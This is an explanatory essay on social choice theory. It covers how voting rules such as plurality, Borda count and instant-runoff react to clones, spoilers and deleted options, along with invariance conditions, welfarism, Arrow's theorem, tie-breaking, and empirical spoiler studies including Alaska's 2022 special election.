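# Preference aggregation and differences that should not matter

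## What preference aggregation is, with an example of a result that changes for no good reason

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one result, which may be a single choice, a ranking or a score for each option. Elections are the familiar example, but hiring committees also do it, as does one person weighing several criteria that rank the options differently. Researchers in social choice theory study these procedures by defining their inputs and outputs exactly, then proving which properties they can have.

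An *aggregation procedure*, or rule, takes everyone's preferences and returns the group's result. A *profile* is the full list of preferences that goes into the rule, one entry per person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule only by the result it gives for each profile, so two sets of counting instructions that always yield the same winner are one rule. This definition lets us make a vague worry about fairness precise by comparing two profiles and asking whether the difference between them is a reason for the results to differ.

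Each entry in a profile is usually a *ranking*, an order of the options from best to worst. It can also be a set of *utilities*, numbers that express how good each option is for that person. Utilities contain more information than rankings. Someone who gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0 has the same ranking as someone who gives them 10, 1 and 0, but minds getting B instead of A much less. This extra information is harder to use because the scale of the numbers may be arbitrary. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten arguably leaves their preferences unchanged, just as converting a length from inches to centimetres doesn't change the length. But a rule that adds up utilities will then give that person ten times the weight.

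### Four rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* begins with 21 voters who rank four options as follows.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under *plurality*, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Here A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B, 6 for C and none for D. Thirteen of the 21 voters put A last.

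The *Borda count* gives an option points for its place on each ballot. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. With *n* options, first place earns *n* − 1 points and each later place earns one point less than the place before it. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. An option's Borda score also equals the total number of times voters rank it above another option, counted across all ballots.

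*Instant-runoff voting* is also called ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote. An option ranked first on more than half the ballots wins. If there is none, the option with the fewest first places drops out, each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option on that ballot, and the count starts again. In this profile, D drops out first and C second. C's six ballots all go to B, so B defeats A by 13 to 8.

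*Head-to-head majority* compares the options two at a time. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An option that beats every other option this way is the *majority winner*, also called the Condorcet winner.

Different rules therefore pick three different winners from the same profile. The rules differ in what they count as support, and each has serious defenders. It is much harder to defend a single rule that gives different results for two profiles when nobody has reason to care about the difference between them.

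### One hundred voters and a duplicate

Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B. Sixty prefer B and 40 prefer A. With only two options, all four rules pick B.

Now suppose we add a third option, B2, which differs from B only in small details, such as the colour of brick in the same building plan. The 60 people who preferred B to A also prefer B2 to A, but they disagree about which version is better. Of these, 31 rank the options B, B2, A, and 29 rank them B2, B, A. The remaining 40 still rank A first, and we assume that they all put B second and B2 last.

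| Rule | With A and B | With A, B and B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B wins, 60 to 40 | A wins with 40; B has 31, B2 has 29 |
| Borda count | B wins, 60 to 40 | B wins with 131; B2 has 89, A has 80 |
| Instant-runoff voting | B wins, 60 to 40 | B2 drops out, then B beats A, 60 to 40 |
| Head-to-head majority | B wins, 60 to 40 | B beats A, 60 to 40, and B2, 71 to 29 |

Under plurality, the winner has changed from B to A even though no voter has changed their preference between the two. An *inconsequential difference* between two inputs is one that gives no reason for a different result, by a standard stated in advance. If the results differ anyway, that is an *unwarranted divergence*. The standard in this example is that adding a second version of an option gives no reason to choose its rival.

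Plurality goes wrong because its ballots record only a first choice. The 29 people who voted for B2 would have been almost as happy with B, but their ballots don't record this, so they have no effect on the contest between A and B. Borda's *On elections by ballot*, published in 1784, gives an example with 21 voters. A won with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 6, although 13 of the voters preferred both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

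Real counts can look very much like the invented one. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes, while two Republicans, Peter Zimmerman and Joe Dunne, took 95,519 and 86,923. Those are 39, 32 and 29 per cent of the three candidates' total. The count doesn't show whether the Republicans cost each other the office. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, points out that plurality elections generally leave voters' full rankings unknown, so nobody can establish from the count that voters saw two candidates as near-duplicates.

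Adding B2 does not change the result under instant-runoff voting, and Tideman gives the general reason. When one of several duplicates is eliminated, its ballots pass to another duplicate as long as one remains. The last duplicate left therefore has the same ballots it would have had if the others had never stood. In the example, the last version of B has 60 ballots, however the 40 supporters of A rank the two versions.

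The table does not show which rules are best overall. The Borda count passes in this case but fails in a similar one, where A is duplicated instead of B and every voter ranks the duplicate, A2, directly below A. The 60 voters now rank B, A, A2 and the 40 rank A, A2, B, so A wins with 140 points to B's 120. Instant-runoff voting can also change its result when an option is added, even if that option is not a duplicate. *Split Cycle* (2020) uses a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where a Democrat would have beaten a Progressive in a two-way race but lost to the Progressive once a Republican was also standing.

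The invented case is also tidier than most real ones, since all 100 voters rank B and B2 next to each other. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) considers such perfect agreement unlikely in any large political election because a few voters will always have unusual preferences. It might well occur in a committee choosing between drafts of one document.

### Names that should not matter, and the majority cycle

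An *invariance condition* requires the result to stay the same under a specified kind of change to the input. The two simplest are *anonymity* and *neutrality*. Anonymity means that the voters' names do not matter, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. Neutrality means that the options' names do not matter, so if two options trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result.

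Anonymity and neutrality together rule out nearly all voting rules. Suppose three voters choose between two options, with ties allowed and abstentions forbidden. There are 8 possible profiles and 3 possible results for each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Under anonymity, the result can depend only on how many votes the first option gets, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Neutrality makes the result at 3 votes mirror the result at 0, and the result at 2 mirror the result at 1, which leaves 3² = 9. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that only majority rule remains if we also require that a change of vote towards an option never hurts that option and always breaks a tie in its favour.

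Both conditions can be disputed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a jury that needs a two-thirds majority to convict violates neutrality, but this may be justified because the law presumes innocence, so "guilty" and "innocent" are not interchangeable labels. Unequal voting weights violate anonymity, and anyone who proposes them should explain to the other voters what the weights are for.

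With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No option beats both of the others, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

No rule that always names exactly one winner can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality on this profile. Suppose a rule elects A. If A is renamed B, B is renamed C and C is renamed A on every ballot, neutrality requires the rule to elect B. But the renamed ballots are B over C over A, C over A over B, and A over B over C. These are the original three ballots cast by different voters, so anonymity requires the rule to elect A again. The same contradiction follows if the rule elects B or C at first. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility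 theorem of 1951 is the most famous result of this general kind, in which conditions that each look reasonable alone conflict with one another.

In practice, the tie has to be broken. Tideman describes the two usual ways, which are a random draw and a decision by a person with the authority to make it. The second way gives up anonymity.

### Why such divergences matter

The simplest objection to an unwarranted divergence is that it makes the result arbitrary. Once B2 is on the ballot, A wins only because somebody listed one plan as two. Nobody can justify that result to 60 of the 100 voters by pointing to anything they want. A vote decided this way has lost most of its claim to represent the voters.

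This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose two clerks run the same plurality vote among the same 100 people. One lists B once because the difference between its two brick colours seems trivial, and the other lists each colour as a separate option. They announce different winners, and each can show that the count was correct. Two honest runs can also disagree in the three-voter cycle if chance breaks the tie, so the same ballots may elect A one day and C the next. But a random draw at least gives every option a known and equal chance. The clerks' voters had no such assurance, and they would probably never learn that the ballot's layout had decided the result.

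People can also change the result on purpose. Tideman recalls standing for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He made a quick calculation and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Someone who controls the order of votes can influence the result as much as someone who controls the list of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters, who rank four options from best to worst as B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. A moderator who wants D to win first puts A against B, and B loses 2 to 1. C then beats A 2 to 1, and D beats C by the same margin. Everyone voted sincerely and the votes were counted correctly, but the group chose D even though all three voters prefer B to D.

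The schoolboy's method was allegedly used in the 2026 American elections too. Alaska's ballot for the US Senate had two candidates named Dan Sullivan, the second allegedly recruited through a well-funded effort. KYUK's *Is Alaska’s election system prone to ballot-stacking and spoilers?* (2026) also cites an Axios report that political spending groups, many with ties to the two major parties, had spent millions of dollars promoting more than 40 potential spoilers in congressional races around the country.

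Alaska uses instant-runoff voting, and a measure to repeal its election system was on the same ballot, so the two campaigns had reason to argue over whether the rule helps. John-Henry Heckendorn, a consultant for the side defending the system, told KYUK that ranking reduces the effect of a spoiler, because a ballot for the last-placed candidate moves to that voter's second choice. Greg Powers, who managed the repeal campaign, replied in effect that some people will choose the spoiler, perhaps by accident, and rank nobody else.

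Both describe the mechanism correctly, but the 100-voter example shows that the protection depends on voters ranking more than their first choice. B has 31 first places and A has 40, so B needs at least 10 of the 29 ballots that transfer when B2 is eliminated. If 21 of those 29 voters had ranked only B2, A would have won by 40 to 39, even though those 21 voters still preferred B to A.

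## Deciding which differences ought to change the result

The two clerks announced different winners because nobody had settled whether the same building plan in two colours of brick counted as one option or two. Someone has to settle such questions before the votes come in, because afterwards the losers have a motive to exaggerate how much a difference matters and the winners have a motive to play it down.

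### Sorting inputs into classes

To state a standard exactly, we can sort every input the procedure might receive into classes, so that two inputs share a class when nothing that distinguishes them is a reason for a different result. Such a sorting is an *equivalence relation*. Any input is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if *p* is equivalent to *q* and *q* to *r*, then *p* is equivalent to *r*. Writing *f* for the rule and ~ for "is equivalent to", the requirement is:

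if *p* ~ *q*, then *f*(*p*) = *f*(*q*).

Each invariance condition comes from a particular choice of ~. With two voters and two options, there are four profiles, because each voter may prefer A or B. Anonymity puts the two profiles with one vote for each option into the same class, which leaves three classes. The economist Amartya Sen applied the same method to utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first specified when two profiles contain the same information, then required the same group ranking for both. For example, if the zero point of each person's scale is arbitrary, adding 5 to all of one person's utilities should not change the group ranking. A rule that adds up utilities meets this requirement, since every option's total rises by 5.

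We also have to say what counts as the same result. If A and B trade places on every ballot, neutrality requires them to trade places in the result too. In the brick example, we might decide that a switch from B to B2 does not count as a different result. Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, makes the general point that a demand for similar judgements in similar circumstances depends on how we define similar judgements and similar circumstances.

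The larger we make the classes of inputs that must give the same result, the fewer differences can affect it. If we put all inputs into a single class, the only rules left return one fixed ranking whatever anyone prefers. Such a rule is useless, even though no duplicate, rewording or swapped ballot can change its result.

### Two kinds of error

A designer therefore has to avoid two errors, which the four possible cases show.

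| | The result should change | The result should not change |
|---|---|---|
| **It changes** | Correct: 11 of the 60 voters who preferred B to A change their minds, and A wins by 51 to 49 | Unwarranted divergence: B2 joins the ballot, and plurality elects A instead of B |
| **It stays the same** | Missed difference: one child's loss grows from a toy to a life, and a majority vote picks the same option | Correct: two voters swap ballots, and B still wins |

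This example of a missed difference adapts one in *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) that *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) retells. Five kindergarten children will get either x or y. Four prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. Suppose first that the fifth child prefers y because it brings one extra toy. A majority vote picks x by 4 to 1, and few people would object. In Pearce's version, the fifth child has a fatal illness and will be cured under y but die under x. The five rankings are the same, so a majority vote picks x again.

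This error is at least as serious as the one that left 60 voters without their preferred building. It is also harder to detect, because the ballots in the two situations are identical. Pearce uses this case to argue against independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that remains in dispute. A designer therefore needs to sort the situations behind the ballots into classes, as well as the ballots themselves.

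*On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) describes conditions on a rule as ways of making some information "inadmissible". Anyone who asks only for rankings has already excluded the strength of people's preferences, perhaps without noticing. The economist Fleurbaey's list of the kinds of information that a comparison of two options may use or exclude gives a designer a good set of questions. It covers people's utilities, the other options, features of the options apart from utility, personal responsibility, people whom the choice does not affect, and limits on what is feasible.

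### Broome's standard: what someone could reasonably care about

One description can cover two different choices. In an example of Sen's that Peitler and Schlag discuss, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems inconsistent until we count taking the last apple as a separate outcome.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked when we may split outcomes in this way. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) presents Broome's example of a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, since turning down a climb to stay in would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which disappears if we split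 staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and staying at home as a coward.

The same trick can make any set of preferences consistent. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can remove the cycle by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. A defender of plurality could likewise say that B with B2 on the ballot is a different option from B without it. If we allowed options to be split without limit, no divergence would be unwarranted.

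Broome counts two outcomes as distinct only when the difference could give someone a rational ground for preferring one of them. Staying at home is worse when it is cowardly, so Maurice may count staying at home with and without cowardice as separate outcomes. Herb may not count choosing Fiat as two outcomes, because which share he rejects does not change what Fiat pays. Broome's principle does not merge B and B2, because someone can reasonably prefer one colour of brick. It does support treating B as the same option when B2 appears, since B's supporters would get the same building.

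Filipović doubts that the principle can settle harder cases. Suppose Maurice climbs because he would otherwise spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly. To decide whether the silliness makes staying at home a different outcome, we must already know whether he can reasonably care about it, which the principle was supposed to help us decide. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that standard decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the chooser, and offers no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. This suits a designer who does not want to tell voters what to care about, but it gives no ground for overruling Herb if he insists that the rejected share matters to him. Isaac Levi held that choosing how much detail to include is itself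 a value judgement. If so, the designer should make that judgement openly and be ready to defend it.

### Welfarism: only people's utilities count

Under *welfarism*, a stricter standard, only people's well-being matters in ranking the options. Two inputs are equivalent whenever each option gives each person the same utility in both. This standard follows from three conditions that many people would accept separately.

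*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to rank the options for every possible combination of utilities and other facts. *Pareto indifference* requires it to rank two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both. *Independence*, here a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ranking of two options to depend only on their utilities and other facts about them. None of the three conditions explicitly forbids the rule from using facts other than utilities, such as who has a right to what.

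*In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) shows how the conditions combine. In the table below, *u* and *v* are lists of everyone's utilities, while *g*, *h*, *g*′ and *h*′ are sets of other facts. The utilities for x and y are the same in situation 4 as in situation 1, but the other facts differ. We want to know whether a rule can rank x and y differently in these two situations.

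| Situation | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u*, *g* | *v*, *h* | anything | anything |
| 2 | *u*, *g* | *v*, *h* | *u*, *g*′ | *v*, *h*′ |
| 3 | *u*, *g*′ | *v*, *h*′ | *u*, *g*′ | *v*, *h*′ |
| 4 | *u*, *g*′ | *v*, *h*′ | anything | anything |

1. Everything about x and y is the same in situations 1 and 2, so by independence the rule ranks them the same way in both.
2. In situation 2, x and z give everyone the same utility, and so do y and w. By Pareto indifference, x ties with z and y ties with w. The rule therefore ranks z against w as it ranks x against y.
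3. Everything about z and w is the same in situations 2 and 3, so independence carries their ranking over.
4. In situation 3, x again ties with z and y with w, so the rule ranks x against y as it ranks z against w.
5. Everything about x and y is the same in situations 3 and 4, so independence carries their ranking over once more.

The rule must therefore rank x and y the same way in situations 1 and 4, so the other facts make no difference to that ranking. Unrestricted domain guarantees that situations 2 and 3 are allowed as inputs. Blackorby and colleagues give a longer proof that needs only three options.

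Steps 2 and 4 also assume that the group's ranking is transitive. *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (Nebel 2024) shows that without transitivity, a rule can satisfy Pareto indifference and still use information besides welfare. Suppose each person is as well off in option a as in option b, and c gives a different distribution of welfare. A rule might tie a with b, as Pareto indifference requires, and tie b with c, yet choose a over c. Welfare can't explain why a beats c when b only ties with it. Nebel rules this out with conditions on redundant options, which give everyone the same welfare as another available option. For instance, removing a redundant option may not make any remaining acceptable option unacceptable.

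### Sen's objection and the welfarist reply

Sen rejects Pareto indifference. In his example, person 1 is poor and hungry, with a utility of 40, and person 2 is rich, with a utility of 100. Transferring food from person 2 to person 1 would change these to 70 and 80. If no food changes hands but person 1, a sadist, tortures person 2, the utilities are again 70 and 80. Pareto indifference makes the transfer and the torture equally good, so if the transfer improves on the starting point, the torture does too.

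Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror of torture rests on what it does to people's welfare. To accept the example, we must believe that torturing someone can replace decent food for the torturer, and that the victim loses no more than a rich person who gives up some food. The example also leaves out the wider harm from a law that permits torture. And if the utilities are equal, ranking the transfer above the torture means preferring it although it makes nobody better off.

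This reply explains why the example is unrealistic, but the theorem assumes unrestricted domain, so a rule must handle unrealistic cases too. Welfarists could instead consider only the actual utilities. Blackorby and colleagues point out that the theorem then needs only Pareto indifference. But that condition has no effect unless two options give every person exactly the same utility. If no two options do, a rule could rank them by non-utility facts alone.

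Sen argues from rights against a different condition, that a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Blackorby and colleagues present a version of this argument with two friends and a violent film.

| Who sees the film | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody | 3 | 1 |

Suppose each friend has the right to decide between going alone and nobody going. Person 1 would rather nobody went, so "nobody" ranks above "person 1". Person 2 would rather go, so "person 2" ranks above "nobody". Then "person 2" ranks above "person 1", even though both friends are better off if person 1 goes than if person 2 does.

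Blackorby and colleagues conclude that such rights should depend on the circumstances. A right to decide makes sense when the decision mainly affects its holder, but here each friend has strong feelings about what the other watches. Defenders of rights may find this protection too weak, since a right to see a film is most useful when somebody else objects.

The two sides differ less in practice than they appear to. Blackorby and colleagues want a broad account of well-being that includes liberty and autonomy, so many of the facts that concern Sen already affect utilities in their framework. Nebel notes that even opponents of welfarism can use his result if they widen each person's entry to include, for example, which of that person's rights an option respects. Either way, the designer has to list the facts that belong in the entry.

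### The tie that remains

Sometimes a rule can name a winner only by using something that is irrelevant by its own standard. This happened in the three-voter cycle, and it can happen with just two voters. Suppose one prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A. Swapping the two names on both ballots gives the same pair of ballots, but with each voter now holding the other's, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a tie. Any rule that names a winner must use a voter's identity, an option's name or something outside the ballots.

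The problem remains even when the voters agree. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) gives the example of an election with one seat and two candidates, where every voter approves of both.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) proves a result that covers sports tournaments as well as elections. If two competitors could swap places without changing the standings or any other data, no rule that always produces a strict order can treat competitors alike. Feys also separates any reasonable tie-breaking rule into two parts. The first groups competitors who are indistinguishable in the data, and these groups are the same for every such rule. The second puts everyone in order, which requires an arbitrary choice, such as a coin toss, alphabetical order or a seeding fixed in advance.

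A committee with an even number of voters can tie when choosing between two options. It can break ties by giving its chair a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or by keeping the status quo, which violates neutrality. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that legislatures keep the status quo.

These failures become rarer as the electorate grows, at a rate that depends on how ties are broken. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) studies this rate for voters whose rankings contain some randomness. If a fixed list of options or a fixed voter breaks ties, the chance of violating anonymity or neutrality falls no faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. A better method first looks for rankings that each have a different number of supporters from every other ranking, and uses the most popular of these to break the tie. With four options, the chance of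 a violation then falls at least as fast as 1/*n*⁶. The method works because it uses the ballots themselves whenever they can break the tie. In the two-voter example they can't, because each ranking has one supporter.

### How often a result flips and how much a flip costs

*Flip frequency* is the share of inconsequential changes that alter the result. *Flip loss* is how much worse one result is than the other, judged by the same people's preferences. Suppose one rule flips in 20 of 100 tests, with a loss of 1 unit each time, while another flips in only one of the 100, with a loss of 50 units. The second rule flips less often, but its average loss per test is 0.5 units, compared with 0.2 for the first.

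The simplest way to measure how bad a change in the result is is to count the voters who oppose it, but this can mislead badly. In the brick example, 60 of the 100 voters oppose a change from B to A, while 71 oppose a change from B to B2. By this measure, changing the brick colour is worse than changing the building.

Utilities correct this. Suppose every voter gains 10 units from getting their preferred building and, if B or B2 is built, another 0.1 from getting their preferred colour of brick. The totals are 607.1 for B, 602.9 for B2 and 400 for A. Changing the result from B to A lowers the total by 207.1 units, while changing it from B to B2 lowers it by only 4.2, which may well be harmless. The calculation assumes that one unit means the same for every voter, which we cannot establish from ballots alone.

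A total can also hide a large loss to one person. If the two voters in the tied example have equally strong preferences, electing A instead of B leaves the total unchanged, yet the tie-break may matter a great deal to each of them. The largest individual loss is therefore worth recording alongside the total.

Declaring all nearly equal results equivalent would stop flips with small losses from counting as errors, but it would also make very unequal results equivalent, because equivalence is transitive. After fifty steps, each to an option 4.2 units worse than the one before, B would be equivalent to an option 210 units worse than itself, and that option is worse than A.

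## Testing what happens when an option is added or removed

A losing option can change the winner even if it resembles no other option on the ballot. To check a procedure for this, we count the ballots, remove one losing option from all of them, move everything below it up a place and count again. A procedure passes this *deletion test* if the winner stays the same whichever loser we remove. A losing option whose removal changes the winner is a *spoiler*.

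People often confuse the deletion test with Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which applies when the list of options stays fixed but voters' opinions change. If no voter changes their ranking of A against B, Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of A against B to stay the same, even if voters change their minds about a third option.

### Changing a ballot and deleting an option

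Suppose five voters use the Borda count to choose between A, B and C.

| What happens | Ballots | Borda points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 3 rank A, B, C; 2 rank B, C, A | A 6, B 7, C 2 | B |
| Two voters move C to last place | 3 rank A, B, C; 2 rank B, A, C | A 8, B 7, C 0 | A |
| We strike C from the ballots | 3 rank A, B; 2 rank B, A | A 3, B 2 | A |
| C withdraws, but the ballots keep C's place | 3 rank A, B, C; 2 rank B, C, A | A 6, B 7 | B |

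Moving C to last place makes A win, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B, so the Borda count violates Arrow's condition. Striking C from the ballots also makes A win, so the Borda count fails the deletion test too. But if C withdraws after the vote and the ballots are counted unchanged, B keeps its lead. A designer therefore has to specify whether removing an option also removes voters' rankings of it.

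Arrow added to the confusion by defending his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the voters' preferences presumably stay the same when a candidate dies, whereas Arrow's condition compares profiles in which preferences differ.

A procedure can also satisfy Arrow's condition and fail the deletion test. For example, a committee might copy its chair's ranking when there are three options and its secretary's when there are two. For each list of options, only one person's view of A and B matters, so Arrow's condition holds. But removing a losing option from the list of three switches the decision from the chair to the secretary, which can change the winner. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, treat the two conditions as equivalent, which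 is correct only if Arrow's condition also applies between ballots with different lists of options.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn a profile of rankings, with ties allowed, into a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
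- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares, on every pair and in every profile.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if each voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, so does the group.

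A standard proof uses *decisive* sets of voters. A set is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever all the set's members do. Under weak Pareto, the set of all voters is decisive. The proof then shrinks this set until one voter is left.

1. Suppose that the members of a set G prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group ranks x above y. Now take a profile in which G's members rank x, y, z, and everyone else puts y above both x and z. The group still ranks x above y, by independence. It ranks y above z, by weak Pareto. It must therefore rank x above z. Nothing in this argument depends on how the voters outside G compare x with z, so G gets its way on that pair whatever they think. Similar steps extend G's power to every other pair, which makes G decisive.
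2. Split a decisive set of two or more voters into two parts, G and H. Let G's members rank x, y, z, let H's members rank y, z, x, and let everyone else rank z, x, y. All of G and H prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. If the group also ranks y above x, it sides with H against everyone else, and step 1 makes H decisive. If it does not, x is at least as good as y and so ranks above z. The group then sides with G against everyone else, and step 1 makes G decisive.
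3. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating step 2 leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

The profile in step 2 is Condorcet's three-voter cycle, with sets of voters in place of individuals. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except social ordering, which fails when this cycle appears.

Slightly relaxing the social ordering requirement does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the rules that meet the other conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can veto a preference opposed to their own.

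Restricting the preferences voters are assumed to have can help more. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as porridge from cold to hot, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority preferences then form a ranking whose top option is the median voter's favourite. A designer can rely on this when everyone is judging the same single quality, such as the size of a budget. The assumption is risky for an election with several issues.

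### Why following majorities conflicts with the deletion test

In the three-voter cycle, the voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With these rankings, a rule also fails the deletion test if it must name one winner and follows the majority whenever only two options are left. If the rule names A, removing B makes C the winner by 2 to 1. If it names B, removing C makes A the winner. If it names C, removing A makes B the winner. In each case, the removed option is a spoiler.

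A designer could avoid this by not always following the majority when there are two options. But by May's theorem, any other rule for two options either treats voters or options unequally, or fails to respond properly when someone changes their vote.

The conflict arises only when there is no majority winner, meaning an option that beats every other head to head. Removing a loser does not change who the majority winner is, so a rule that always elects the majority winner has no spoilers when there is one. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found a majority winner in 99.0 per cent of 521 single-winner elections, so such a rule could have had spoilers in at most about 1 per cent of them. Some rules in common use do not always elect the majority winner, and they can have spoilers even when majority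 preferences contain no cycle.

### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Alaska used instant-runoff voting to fill its seat in the US House of Representatives. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for the three main candidates, the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich.

| First choice | Total | Next choice on those ballots |
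|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | mostly Begich |
| Palin | 58,974 | 34,078 Begich; 3,659 Peltola; 21,237 nobody |
| Begich | 53,810 | 27,070 Palin; 15,478 Peltola; 11,262 nobody |

Begich dropped out first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. If we strike Palin from the ballots instead, her votes move to the other two, and Begich beats Peltola by about 87,900 to 79,500. Begich also beats Palin head to head, by about 101,200 to 63,600. He was the majority winner, and Palin was a spoiler. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text puts Begich's total against Peltola at 93,052, but the ballots they list add up to 87,888.)

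If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won instead of Peltola. Those voters would have preferred that result.

It is less clear that Palin was an irrelevant alternative. She had more first choices than Begich, and *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) acknowledges that it seems natural for a candidate's departure to change a race. The stronger complaint is that the same voters would have chosen Begich over Peltola by about 8,400 votes in a two-way race, and Palin's presence gave none of them a reason to think better of Peltola.

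### How often spoilers occur

Calia and colleagues ran the deletion test on ballots from 444 single-winner elections, held by political bodies and large organisations. Miller's *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect* (2023) covers 2,642 English constituency contests between 1992 and 2010. English voters name only one candidate, so Miller inferred their second choices from national surveys. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024), Brubach, Jones and colleagues studied 999 Scottish council elections that each filled several seats. They counted an election as spoiled if removing a loser changed the set of winners.

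| Study | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calia and colleagues, 444 elections | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Miller, 2,642 contests | 11.3% | 4.6% | not reported |
| Brubach and colleagues, 999 elections | 10.5% | 4.9% | 4.4% or 16.5% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Calia and colleagues count spoiler candidates per election, while the others count spoiled elections. The Scottish figures are for the nearest multi-seat versions of each rule. The two Borda figures differ only in how the count treats candidates a voter leaves unranked. Spoilers appear in 44 elections if those candidates get no points and in 165 if they get the points for the next free place.

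The exact rules also affect how often spoilers occur under the single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant-runoff. Scotland's version had spoilers in 49 elections, while Meek's version had them in 24. Meek's version lowers the number of votes needed for a seat as ballots run out of names, and it lets elected candidates keep receiving transfers. A method that chooses the whole group of winners by head-to-head majorities had spoilers in only four.

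All these studies find more spoilers under plurality than under instant-runoff voting, and Miller proves that plurality cannot have fewer in three-candidate races. Under either rule, such a race has a spoiler exactly when the winner isn't the majority winner. If plurality elects the majority winner, instant-runoff does too, because that candidate has the most first choices, reaches the final pair and wins it. Instant-runoff also prevents the kind of spoiler people complain about most. The candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated first and cannot affect the final pair, so only the loser who reaches that pair, such as Palin, can be a spoiler.

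The average rate of spoilers understates how often they occur in close three-way races, the elections people are likely to worry about. In Miller's data, spoilers appeared only when the third-placed candidate had at least about 7 per cent of first choices under plurality, or 10 per cent under instant-runoff. More than half of the closest three-way races had a spoiler under either rule. Graham-Squire and McCune cite an earlier study that found spoilers in only two of 170 American instant-runoff elections, but most elections are not close three-way contests.

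Incomplete ballots may also hide spoilers. Across 430 of the elections that Calia and colleagues examined, 41.8 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate. If that candidate is removed, the ballot records no preference among the others, even if the voter has one. Brubach and colleagues add that voters and parties might have behaved differently under another rule, so recounting Scottish ballots by the Borda count does not show what a Borda election would have produced.

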